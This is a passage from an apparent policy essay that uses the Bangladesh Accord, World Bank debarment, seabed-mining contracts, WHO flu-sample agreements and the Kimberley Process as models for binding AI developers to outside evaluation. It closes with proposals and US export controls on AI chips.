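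In 2016 the two federations brought claims against two brands, accusing them of not making suppliers fix dangerous factories on time and not helping the suppliers pay for the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental organisation, administered both cases and kept the brands' names confidential. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that the claims could proceed. One brand settled that December. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

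The threat of enforcement seems to have been enough to make both brands settle, so no court has had to decide whether to enforce an award under the Accord. By 2018 factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards that inspectors found in their first visits, though the brands' purchasing power probably contributed more to this than the two arbitrations did.

The Accord's enforceability deterred some companies. Walmart and Gap refused to sign, and Gap openly objected to the legal liability. Both joined other North American companies in a rival scheme that gave unions no right to take them to arbitration. The local government's cooperation also mattered. In 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord's office to close, and after long negotiations a local body took over the inspections in 2020.

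### Who could bring the claim

An AI version of the Bangladesh Accord would need a precise duty in place of "where appropriate", an arbitration clause and another party with the right to sue. That party is harder to find than it was in Bangladesh, where unions represented the people whom an unsafe factory might kill. A dangerous model could harm almost anyone, and no union represents all of those people.

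An evaluator that a developer turned away would be the obvious claimant, but evaluators depend on developers for future access and sometimes for income, so few would want to sue one. Government testing institutes are less dependent. CAISI already has written agreements, but its director calls them "collaborations", which suggests he would be unlikely to go to arbitration over one. CAISI is also part of the host state's government, so it would enforce a contract only as firmly as the White House wished. Britain's AI Security Institute would be freer of that pressure, though the US government could still put pressure on the British government.

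Large customers have more leverage. A group of banks, hospitals or small countries could write the duty into their purchase contracts, as Mia Mottley wanted to do by making a kill switch a condition of sale. Rival developers that exchanged promises would watch one another closely, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. The closest match to the Accord would be a new foundation that signed the same contract with every willing developer and had evaluators, customers and insurers on its board as well as companies. An international organisation could also sign the contract.

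The contract would need careful drafting because the United States applies the New York Convention only to disputes that its law treats as commercial, and a developer might argue that a safety promise is not commercial. Rules for human rights arbitrations, which lawyers launched in The Hague in 2019, address this by having the parties agree in advance that their relationship is commercial.

### An evaluator with a signed pledge

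Suppose the American developer that turns away an outside evaluator had agreed to all four texts. Under the Seoul commitments, it could reply that outside evaluation was not "appropriate" this time. The White House accord requires it to have an external auditor, but doesn't require it to use this evaluator or to have the audit done before this release. It could tell the Paris signatories that it was following its existing practices. The Dumfries principles contain no commitment specific enough to break. The evaluator could embarrass the company publicly, and might interest California's attorney general if the company's own framework had promised outside testing.

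Under a contract like the Bangladesh Accord, the developer would be in breach on the day it released the model. But the two garment claims took more than a year to settle, and by then the developer might have released several newer models. Factory owners can still make repairs after a late ruling, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator who can rule within about two weeks, though courts enforce temporary orders less consistently than final awards.

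Money paid in advance would avoid some of this. Each developer could deposit a large sum with a neutral bank, which would pay it to the foundation if an arbitrator found that the developer had released a model without the agreed evaluation. Nobody would then have to pursue the developer's assets in an American court. The sum would have to be very large to deter a company that expects billions from a new model, and a developer seems unlikely to agree to that unless its customers insisted or a disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza had just happened.

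## Contracts between international bodies and companies

To collect money from a clothing brand that refused to pay, the unions behind the Bangladesh Accord would have needed a court in its home country. An international body that controls something a company wants has an easier remedy. It can write its conditions into a contract and stop supplying the money, permit or material if the company breaks them. No parliament has to pass a law first, and the host state doesn't have to seize anything. (Governments use a similar technique when they approve a foreign investment only after the company signs a mitigation agreement.)

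Some international bodies offer companies a resource on the condition that they sign a contract accepting the body's rules. The World Bank does this with money for public works, the International Seabed Authority with rights to explore the ocean floor, and the World Health Organization (WHO) with samples of flu virus. Member states wrote the rules of all three bodies, but the contracts bind companies directly. This works only on companies that want what the body offers.

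### The World Bank's blacklist

The World Bank Group commits more than $100 billion a year, much of it in loans to governments for projects such as roads and power lines. The borrowing government usually runs the tender and signs the contract with the winning firm, so the Bank isn't a party to it. But the loan agreement requires the government to follow the Bank's procurement rules and use its standard tender documents. These documents require each bidder to accept the Bank's anti-corruption rules and sanctions system, and to let the Bank inspect its accounts and records.

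The system covers fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction, according to a brochure from the World Bank. Obstruction includes blocking an inspection, so the Bank can punish a company for keeping its investigators out even if it never proves the original suspicion. A case goes through these stages:

1. The Bank's investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, look into an allegation. If they find credible evidence, they can negotiate a settlement with the company or bring a case, as UNODC's *World Bank Sanctions System* explains.
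2. A Suspension and Debarment Officer, who works separately from the investigators, reviews the evidence. If it is sufficient, the officer sends the company the accusations, the evidence and a recommended sanction. The company has 30 days to respond, and usually cannot win new Bank-financed contracts in the meantime.
3. If the company doesn't contest the case, the recommended sanction takes effect. Roughly two thirds of cases have ended this way, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Forget Me Not*.
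4. If the company does contest it, a Sanctions Board considers the case afresh and makes a final decision.

Under the World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023), the Bank's investigators must show that misconduct was "more likely than not". This standard is much easier to meet than the one in a criminal trial. Arnold & Porter's *The World Bank Sanctions System* (2017) points out that the Bank cannot rely on national police and courts to protect its money, which partly explains why it is less forgiving of past misconduct than the US government is with its own contractors.

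The usual sanction is debarment, which excludes a company from contracts that an institution finances or awards. By default, debarment lasts at least three years and ends only once the company has met certain conditions. The company can still finish the contracts it already has. According to the World Bank's *Sanctions Procedures* (2012), the system has also covered fraud and corruption in the Bank's own purchasing since 2010.

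In the same year, the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks agreed to enforce one another's debarments if they last more than a year. A firm debarred for paying a bribe on a road project in Kenya can therefore lose work in Peru. The system is in regular use. In the year to June 2025, complaints to the World Bank rose and the number of sanctions it imposed held steady, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).

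### SNC-Lavalin

In April 2013 the World Bank (2013) debarred SNC-Lavalin Inc., a Canadian engineering company, and more than 100 of its affiliates for ten years. The main reason was misconduct related to the Padma bridge in Bangladesh, for which the Bank had cancelled a $1.2 billion loan the year before. It was the longest debarment any company had agreed to in a settlement with the Bank. SNC-Lavalin Inc. accounted for more than 60% of its parent group's business.

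The direct cost to SNC-Lavalin was probably small. The company said international development projects had historically brought in 1% of its revenue, and the settlement included no fine, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *SNC-Lavalin settles with World Bank over Bangladesh bridge*. Even so, it replaced much of its leadership and hired a chief compliance officer. CTV News' *SNC-Lavalin no longer on the World Bank's blacklist* reported that the World Bank removed the company from its blacklist after eight years.

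It is hard to say how much the Bank contributed to this reform. Canadian police were investigating SNC-Lavalin at the same time, and in 2015 prosecutors charged it over bribes in Libya. A conviction could have barred it from Canadian federal contracts for ten years. The company lobbied so hard to avoid a trial that the affair became a political crisis for Justin Trudeau's government in 2019. It seems to have feared losing the Canadian government's business far more than losing the Bank's.

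The Padma case also shows how independent the Bank's system is of national courts. In 2016 Canada's Supreme Court held that the Bank's legal immunity meant its investigators did not have to give their files to defendants in a criminal case about the bridge. The next year an Ontario court excluded the wiretap evidence and acquitted the three remaining defendants. Neither ruling affected the debarment, because SNC-Lavalin had accepted it by contract. Whether this independence is a strength depends on how much one trusts the Bank, since a company it sanctions wrongly has almost no other way to challenge the decision.

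### Exploring the deep seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals on the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of humankind" and puts the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, in charge of them. The Authority's members are 172 states and the EU. Mining companies mainly want the potato-sized nodules on the floor of the Pacific, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

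A private company can explore for minerals on the international seabed only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and only if a member state sponsors it. The sponsor must be the company's state of nationality or a state that controls it, directly or through its nationals. The sponsor must supervise the company under its own law, so the Authority binds the company partly through a state. But the company also owes duties directly to the Authority, including a duty to follow the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Authority's regulations. In return, it gets exclusive rights to explore its area for 15 years. The Authority had 21 contractors in early 2026.

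The International Seabed Authority can fine a contractor that breaks the rules, and can suspend or end the contract if the contractor commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings. Either side can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Courts in member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them. On paper, this may be the most complete example in international law of an international body binding companies directly.

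### The Metals Company goes to Washington

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) signed a contract with the Authority in July 2011. Its sponsor is Nauru, a Pacific island state, and its parent is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The contract allowed NORI to explore, but it needed a further permit to mine. The Authority couldn't issue one because it had not finished the mining regulations, which it has been drafting since 2014.

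In March 2025 the parent's American subsidiary, TMC USA, announced that it would apply for a permit under US law instead. The United States never joined the Convention, and the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). In April, President Trump ordered agencies to help the industry (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). TMC USA then applied for many of the same areas that its sister companies held under contracts with the Authority.

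The Authority's Council, its 36-member executive body, ordered an inquiry in July 2025 into whether any contractors were breaking their promise to respect the Convention, including through indirect actions. The Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all replied that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful.

The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission picked out two contractors for closer attention. In March it asked NORI whether the company had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate seabed minerals outside the Convention, whether it had acted inconsistently with its own exclusive rights, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reproduces the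 questions.

NORI replied by asking about the procedure and the legal basis for the questions. In June it sued the Authority, as did Tonga Offshore Mining, another subsidiary of The Metals Company. These were the first disputes between contractors and the Authority to reach the Chamber. NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry until they had decided the case.

On 18 July the judges unanimously let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions properly, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). They also stressed that a contractor has no independent title to seabed minerals, only the rights given by the Convention and its contract. The Metals Company welcomed the ruling as proof that courts could supervise the Authority.

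Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract for five years, as the International Seabed Authority (2026) recorded. The Council had found that the company met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). France, Germany and several other countries insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace complained that data NORI had collected under its contract had directly informed the American applications. If so, the contract had given the company some of the data it needed to operate outside the Authority's system.

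Neither the inquiry nor the American application had reached a conclusion by early December 2026. The Council gave the Commission until the second part of the 2027 session to clarify its questions to the contractors, and the Council will not resume work on the mining regulations until March. In the United States, NOAA certified that TMC USA's exploration application met its requirements. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

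The Authority may still be able to make mining under an American permit difficult. Member states must not recognise rights to minerals that a company takes outside the Convention, and The Metals Company has relied on partners based in two member states, Switzerland for its mining ship and Japan for processing. However, the Swiss and Japanese governments would have to act, so the Authority would again be binding the company only indirectly.

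Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the United States also has duties, even though it has not joined the Convention. Customary law obliges it to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining starts, and the sediment that mining stirs up will spread beyond the area covered by an American licence. The argument seems strong on the law, but it puts the duties on the state that issues the licence, so somebody would still have to enforce them against the United States.

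### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has to deal with companies richer than most mining companies. Flu vaccine makers need current virus samples, which national laboratories collect and share through a WHO network. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and feared it could not afford the vaccine.

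WHO's members took four years to agree on a solution, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. A company outside the laboratory network that wants samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential has to sign a standard contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments:

- donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
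- reserving at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices
- donating an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs
- reserving an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- giving such licences free of royalties

Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, roughly half the network's running costs when the framework began. More than a dozen vaccine and drug makers, including GSK and Sanofi, have signed the contract, which provides for binding arbitration if negotiation fails. GSK's obligation to donate vaccine comes from this contract, so no state had to pass a law to impose it.

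The payments have arrived fairly reliably, but there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies will deliver the vaccine. The state where a manufacturer is based could also stop it from fulfilling a WHO contract. In March 2021 India restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccines from the Serum Institute, a private manufacturer that had contracts to supply poorer countries.

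Another weakness of the flu contract is that it applies when a company receives biological material, so a company that works only from a published genetic sequence can avoid it. In January 2020 Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine without a sample of the virus, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the sequence.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the bargain to other diseases and close this gap. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its production of vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half of it donated. Binding contracts with WHO would set out these duties. But the Assembly left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and asked negotiators to finish it by May 2026. Early that year, governments were still arguing over how far to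 standardise the contracts and whether people who download sequences should have to register and accept terms. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The dispute over registration is the most relevant to AI. Developing countries fear that anonymous access to sequences would let companies benefit without signing anything. Many scientists and richer governments reply that barriers would slow research when speed matters most. Both sides are probably right, and an international body that published useful AI safety data would face much the same choice between open access and registration.

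### Where the leverage comes from

A contract with an international body constrains a company when the body holds something valuable that the company can't get from a state outside the arrangement. WHO comes closest to this with its supply of new flu samples. Laboratories in more than a hundred countries provide them, and even the United States, which left WHO in January 2026, would struggle to collect as many on its own. WHO's leverage shrinks as genetic sequences replace physical samples.

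The Authority's contracts are stricter than WHO's, but its monopoly is only legal. A company can physically mine the same nodules whoever issues the permit, and a powerful state outside the Convention was willing to issue one. The Authority was also slow to offer the permit that The Metals Company wanted. It might have kept the company inside the system by finishing its regulations by 2020, though this is speculative because some members do not want mining to start at all.

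The World Bank has many competitors, including private lenders and China's state banks. Bangladesh eventually paid for the Padma bridge itself, and a Chinese contractor built it. Debarment still matters to engineering firms that depend on work in poor countries, partly because the main development banks enforce one another's debarments, but it would matter less to a firm with other customers.

### What could a frontier developer want?

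International bodies have little that the largest AI developers cannot get elsewhere, although some of it could be worth more to the developers than its price.

Procurement is the easiest place to start because it needs no new institution. UN organisations together buy about $25 billion of goods and services a year. If they spent 1% of that on frontier models, developers would share $250 million, whereas OpenAI alone earned about $13 billion in 2025. The World Bank could add to this pressure by requiring AI systems in the projects it finances to use only models that an outside evaluator has tested. The bidder would often be a local software firm that rents access to an American model, so the rule would reach the developer through its customer. The United States would have a good chance of blocking such a rule because it has about 16% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm and by custom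 chooses the Bank's president.

Public finance looks like an even weaker way to bind frontier developers. The World Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, already attaches social and environmental conditions to its loans to companies that build data centres in Africa, and it could add conditions on AI safety. These might influence a regional cloud company, but a frontier developer that disliked them could raise money elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to raise up to $40 billion from private investors in a single round.

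An international body would have to offer an enormous amount of shared compute to attract a leading AI developer. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025 with European funding, has about 24,000 advanced chips. In the same year, xAI was using around 200,000 at a single site in Memphis. An international pool of compute would be very useful to universities and small developers, and the body running it could bind them to strict testing rules, but they are not the developers that most need testing.

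Data is more promising in principle, because international bodies do hold records that developers want. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its weather model, on decades of data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation. The centre offers this data to everyone for free. Restricting it by contract would sacrifice much of its scientific value, and the centre couldn't recover the copies that companies already have. Confidential data that changes constantly would give a body more leverage. One example would be a pooled record of attacks on AI models and accidents involving them, open only to developers that contribute and admit evaluators. But a handful of American companies develop many of the most advanced models, so they could build their own pool without an international body.

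Recognised evaluation seems the best of these options. WHO already does something similar for medicines. A vaccine maker that wants to sell to UN agencies applies for "prequalification", pays fees, submits its test results and lets WHO inspect its factory. Companies volunteer because UNICEF, which buys vaccines for nearly half the world's children, generally requires it. A frontier developer might similarly welcome one respected evaluation that dozens of governments accepted, since it could otherwise face dozens of separate ones. However, the certificate would have little value until those governments or some large buyers insisted on it. The United States could also offer its own certificate and press its allies to accept that instead, much as it offered The Metals Company its own permit.

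### When the developer says no

No frontier developer appears to have a contract with an international body that requires outside evaluation before a release. The American company in the refusal example would therefore breach no contract by refusing, and an international body would have nothing important to take away from the company.

Suppose the company had signed a contract like the World Bank's. Refusing the evaluator would then resemble obstruction, which is an offence in itself, so nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. All the main development banks could bar the company from work they finance for at least three years. Washington could not easily prevent this, because the banks would only be withholding their own money. But if the company earned about 1% of its revenue from such work, as SNC-Lavalin did, it might well release the model and accept the loss. A competitor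 that hoped to sell mainly to governments in Africa and South Asia would have more reason to let the evaluator in.

An international body also has more leverage if it sets its conditions before granting a benefit. The Authority had already given NORI its exclusive rights when it began asking questions, and after a year of letters and hearings it still had no answers. WHO, by contrast, doesn't release a pandemic flu sample to a manufacturer until the contract is in place. An international body that offered certificates to AI developers could likewise require an evaluation of each new model before certifying it. A company that refused would not get the certificate, and it would be up to the company to reapply if it wanted one.

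## The Kimberley Process and trade restricted to certified participants

A certificate puts pressure on a company only if the market shuts out those who lack one. Since 1 January 2003, governments have tried to do this for rough diamonds through the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme under which goods may enter a market only with proof that they meet agreed rules.

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for weapons. The UN Security Council banned imports of these stones, but smugglers passed them off as legal ones. The bans did not end the trade or the wars, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002). In May 2000 southern African producers met in Kimberley, South Africa, to look for a better approach. Importing countries and diamond companies joined the talks, as did campaign groups such as Global Witness,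 a British organisation that had exposed how diamonds paid for Angola's war.

### From the mine to the buyer

A legal shipment goes through roughly these steps:

1. The exporter takes a parcel of stones to an office that its government has designated. Officials there issue a numbered certificate that states the parcel's weight and value and names the exporter and importer.
2. The stones travel in a sealed, tamper-resistant container.
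3. Officials in the importing country compare the shipment with the certificate. EU officials can open every container or choose the risky ones, and they detain a shipment if its certificate is missing or someone has broken the seal.
4. The importing country confirms receipt to the exporting one.
5. Governments publish trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year, which makes it easier to spot a country that exports more than it mines.

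Participants also refuse to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. They pass their own laws to make this compulsory, since it is not a treaty obligation and the core document of the Kimberley Process (2017) only recommends what participants "should" do.

A mining company in Botswana is therefore under Botswana's law, and the scheme binds it only indirectly. But the company has a strong commercial reason to comply, because without a certificate it could sell only to smugglers, who pay less. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), and they include all the main places that cut and trade diamonds. Customs officers in Antwerp or Mumbai can stop the company's stones without asking Botswana's permission. However, they rely heavily on a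 certificate that Botswana's officials issued, so a corrupt or careless exporting government can undermine the whole scheme.

The diamond industry added a system of warranties. Traders guarantee on each invoice that the stones are not conflict diamonds, and independent auditors check their records. To win EU recognition, a traders' association must expel members who seriously break the rules, and it must publicise the expulsions. In return, EU officials can accept a member's signed declaration as proof that it imported its stones legally. The system's weakness is that a trader may base its guarantee on the previous seller's, so honest traders can unknowingly repeat a false guarantee made near the mine.

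The trade ban also needed an exemption from world trade rules, because governments normally can't refuse goods from one World Trade Organization (WTO) member that they accept from another. On 15 May 2003 the WTO waived three provisions of its main agreement on goods for countries that banned diamond trade with non-participants, according to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003). The waiver originally ran to the end of 2006. WTO members have renewed it several times, and another extension was on their agenda in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

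### Marange

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Negotiators had Angola and Sierra Leone in mind. Governments were unlikely to agree unanimously to a definition that covered their own soldiers.

In 2006 people began digging for diamonds at Marange in eastern Zimbabwe, and tens of thousands soon joined them. In October 2008 the army took over the fields. Soldiers fired on miners from the ground and from helicopters, and Human Rights Watch concluded that they had killed more than 200 people. The diamonds did not count as conflict diamonds because the killings were carried out by government soldiers, not rebels.

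The scheme had other grounds to act, because smuggling and poor controls at Marange broke its minimum standards. A review team that visited in 2009 recommended suspending Zimbabwe. But participants decide by consensus, and several of Zimbabwe's neighbours opposed suspension. That November the participants settled for a work plan and a monitor who had to approve exports from Marange.

In March 2011 the scheme's chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that Zimbabwe could export Marange diamonds immediately. *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that the United States objected and threatened to act against buyers. It could act against them because a state company with a large stake in the fields was under American sanctions. In November the participants formally allowed several Marange mines to export.

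Global Witness left the scheme on 5 December 2011. It said the participants had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, tolerated years of rule-breaking by Venezuela, and would not stop diamonds from fuelling violence in Zimbabwe. Other campaign groups stayed, but they are observers and cannot block a decision.

### Smuggling from the Central African Republic

In March 2013 a rebel coalition, the Séléka, seized power in the Central African Republic. This was much closer to the kind of conflict the founders had in mind, and within two months the participants had suspended the country. Legal exports stopped, but mining continued. UN experts estimated in late 2014 that smugglers had since taken about 140,000 carats out of the country, worth some $24 million. Once a stone reached Cameroon or another neighbouring country, a trader could try to pass it off as local and get a genuine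 certificate.

The participants had agreed on the facts and imposed the strongest measure they had, so neither the definition nor the consensus rule explains much of this. The trouble was that diamonds are small, the borders are long and officials had few means of checking where a stone came from. The Kimberley Process has also warned traders about fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of Congo.

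From 2016 the scheme let the Central African Republic export diamonds from areas the scheme judged to be under proper control, and in November 2024 it lifted the remaining restrictions. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*, the scheme then no longer classed any diamonds as conflict diamonds. The month before, the International Crisis Group had reported that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas.

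### The deadlock over Russia

Russia mines nearly a third of the world's diamonds, and its largest producer, Alrosa, is partly state-owned. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine and Western governments wanted the Kimberley Process to discuss whether diamonds were helping to pay for the war. But the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel movements, which leaves out diamonds that finance a government's war, and Russia could block any decision.

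The British government said Russia had "again abused the rules around consensus" to prevent a discussion at the annual meeting in November 2024 (UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024)). Earlier that year, Russia had answered similar criticism by accusing Western countries of sabotaging the scheme for geopolitical reasons, according to Africanews' *UN assembly adopts resolution supporting ongoing efforts to eliminate blood diamonds trade* (2024).

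The EU and the other G7 countries eventually imposed their own ban on Russian diamonds. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, says the ban followed Russia's continued refusal to let the scheme address the issue. Together these countries buy a large share of the world's diamonds, so they could hurt Alrosa without a consensus that included Russia. They also had to plan their own system for tracing stones, because an ordinary Kimberley certificate would not contain enough information about mixed parcels.

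In 2025 the participants came close to agreeing on a broader definition, which would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and "other non-state actors", according to Jeweller, a trade magazine. It would still have left out Marange. The EU wanted the definition to include systematic violence by states as well (EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025)). The meeting in Dubai that November ended without agreement. The scheme's chair, Ahmed Bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, blamed "a handful of states" (Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition*), while the campaign groups said that vetoes had come from all sides.

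The latest annual meeting, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 without a change to the definition of conflict diamonds. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, told delegates at the start, "We need a decision on two words". IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that he will ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take the matter up. The participants did adopt four administrative decisions, on the secretariat's funding, its budget, a gap in the leadership and the choice of Armenia as chair for 2028.

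### The case for the scheme

South Africa's mining minister said in 2013 that 99% of the diamonds in world trade were conflict-free (SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013)). Estimates for the late 1990s had put the conflict share at between 4% and 15%. The UN General Assembly's *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025) also credits the scheme with helping to stem the flow of conflict diamonds and improving the lives of people who depend on the trade. (Its sponsors included Zimbabwe.)

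These figures overstate the scheme's effect. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first certificate was issued, and the 99% figure uses the narrow definition. But the scheme probably helped governments collect revenue. Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports rose from about $42 million in 2002 to about $142 million in 2005, and peace alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

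The scheme has also successfully punished a government. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo, which could not explain why it was exporting far more diamonds than it seemed to mine. Congo lost its legal market, tightened its controls and returned in 2007. Unlike Zimbabwe or Russia, Congo was a small producer with few allies among the participants.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would qualify if its laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards for frontier AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

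Trager and colleagues took their main models from aviation, shipping and money laundering, but the Kimberley Process also works by banning trade with outsiders. They proposed certifying countries partly so that national regulators, not foreign inspectors, would deal with developers, which should make governments less worried about the theft of trade secrets. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

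Under the plan, a country would eventually have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments that wanted to spare an offender would have to organise to do so. Kimberley participants likewise ban trade with outsiders automatically, but they need a consensus to suspend one another. An AI organisation with the same consensus rule would probably struggle to suspend a powerful member. Trager and colleagues want a board that balances countries with frontier developers against those without, and that also includes technical experts and civil society.

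The import ban would be hard to apply, because a customs officer can see a diamond but cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a car or wrote its software. Governments might also need a WTO waiver, as they did for diamonds. WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so the United States could block a waiver for a ban aimed at its own companies. The other governments could instead rely on the WTO's national security exception, though the United States would surely dispute that.

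### The Secure Chips Agreement

Controls would be easier to apply to chips than to everything that AI helps to make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips.

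Belfield proposes starting with a registry in which each chip has a unique number. Owners would then have to record each transfer, and inspectors would check random samples of chips. Later, features built into the chips could help show where they are or how their owners are using them.

Belfield points out that many steps in the production of AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear exporters control. ASML of the Netherlands, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips. The contrast with diamonds is even greater:

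| | Rough diamonds | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces them | About twenty countries, with many thousands of people digging by hand | A few companies, which mostly rely on the same suppliers | A few frontier developers, though anyone with a copy can make another |
| How well officials can trace them | A certificate covers a parcel, which may mix stones from several countries | Each chip could have its own number, but sellers often lose sight of it after delivery | Hardly at all once they are public |
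| How people smuggle them | In a pocket | In servers with false papers | Over the internet |

The last column shows the most serious problem for the proposal. The weights of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Meta gave researchers controlled access to the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, and someone leaked them within about a week. A country without a certificate could therefore use models it could not train. It would still need chips to run them, but far fewer than for training.

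Belfield also assumes that better models will continue to need much more compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run them. He acknowledges that his plan would be less effective if developers could train frontier models on fewer chips, or on chips spread over many small sites.

### American export controls

No Secure Chips Agreement exists, but the United States has export controls on chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and a year later it closed some loopholes. Belfield calls these rules the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime".

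The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, when it published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits, and rivals such as China and Russia remained largely shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. It resembled Belfield's plan, except that one government drew up the groups and based them mainly on security and alliances. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

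Since then, the US government has also sought payment for access to chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 allowed officials to approve such sales case by case, while Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Neither this rule nor the Biden rule made access depend on whether the buyer's country required outside testing of AI models.

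Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about where chips go. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. People in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.

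*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this is hard to stop. The controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but the rules provide no means of doing either. They also can't prevent a restricted company from combining many weaker chips, or from renting advanced ones abroad if a cloud provider doesn't check its customers properly.

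Better hardware could help, though slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and limit their own use would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would weaken the approach. Ansari argues that the hardware does not need to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors use seals in much the same way.

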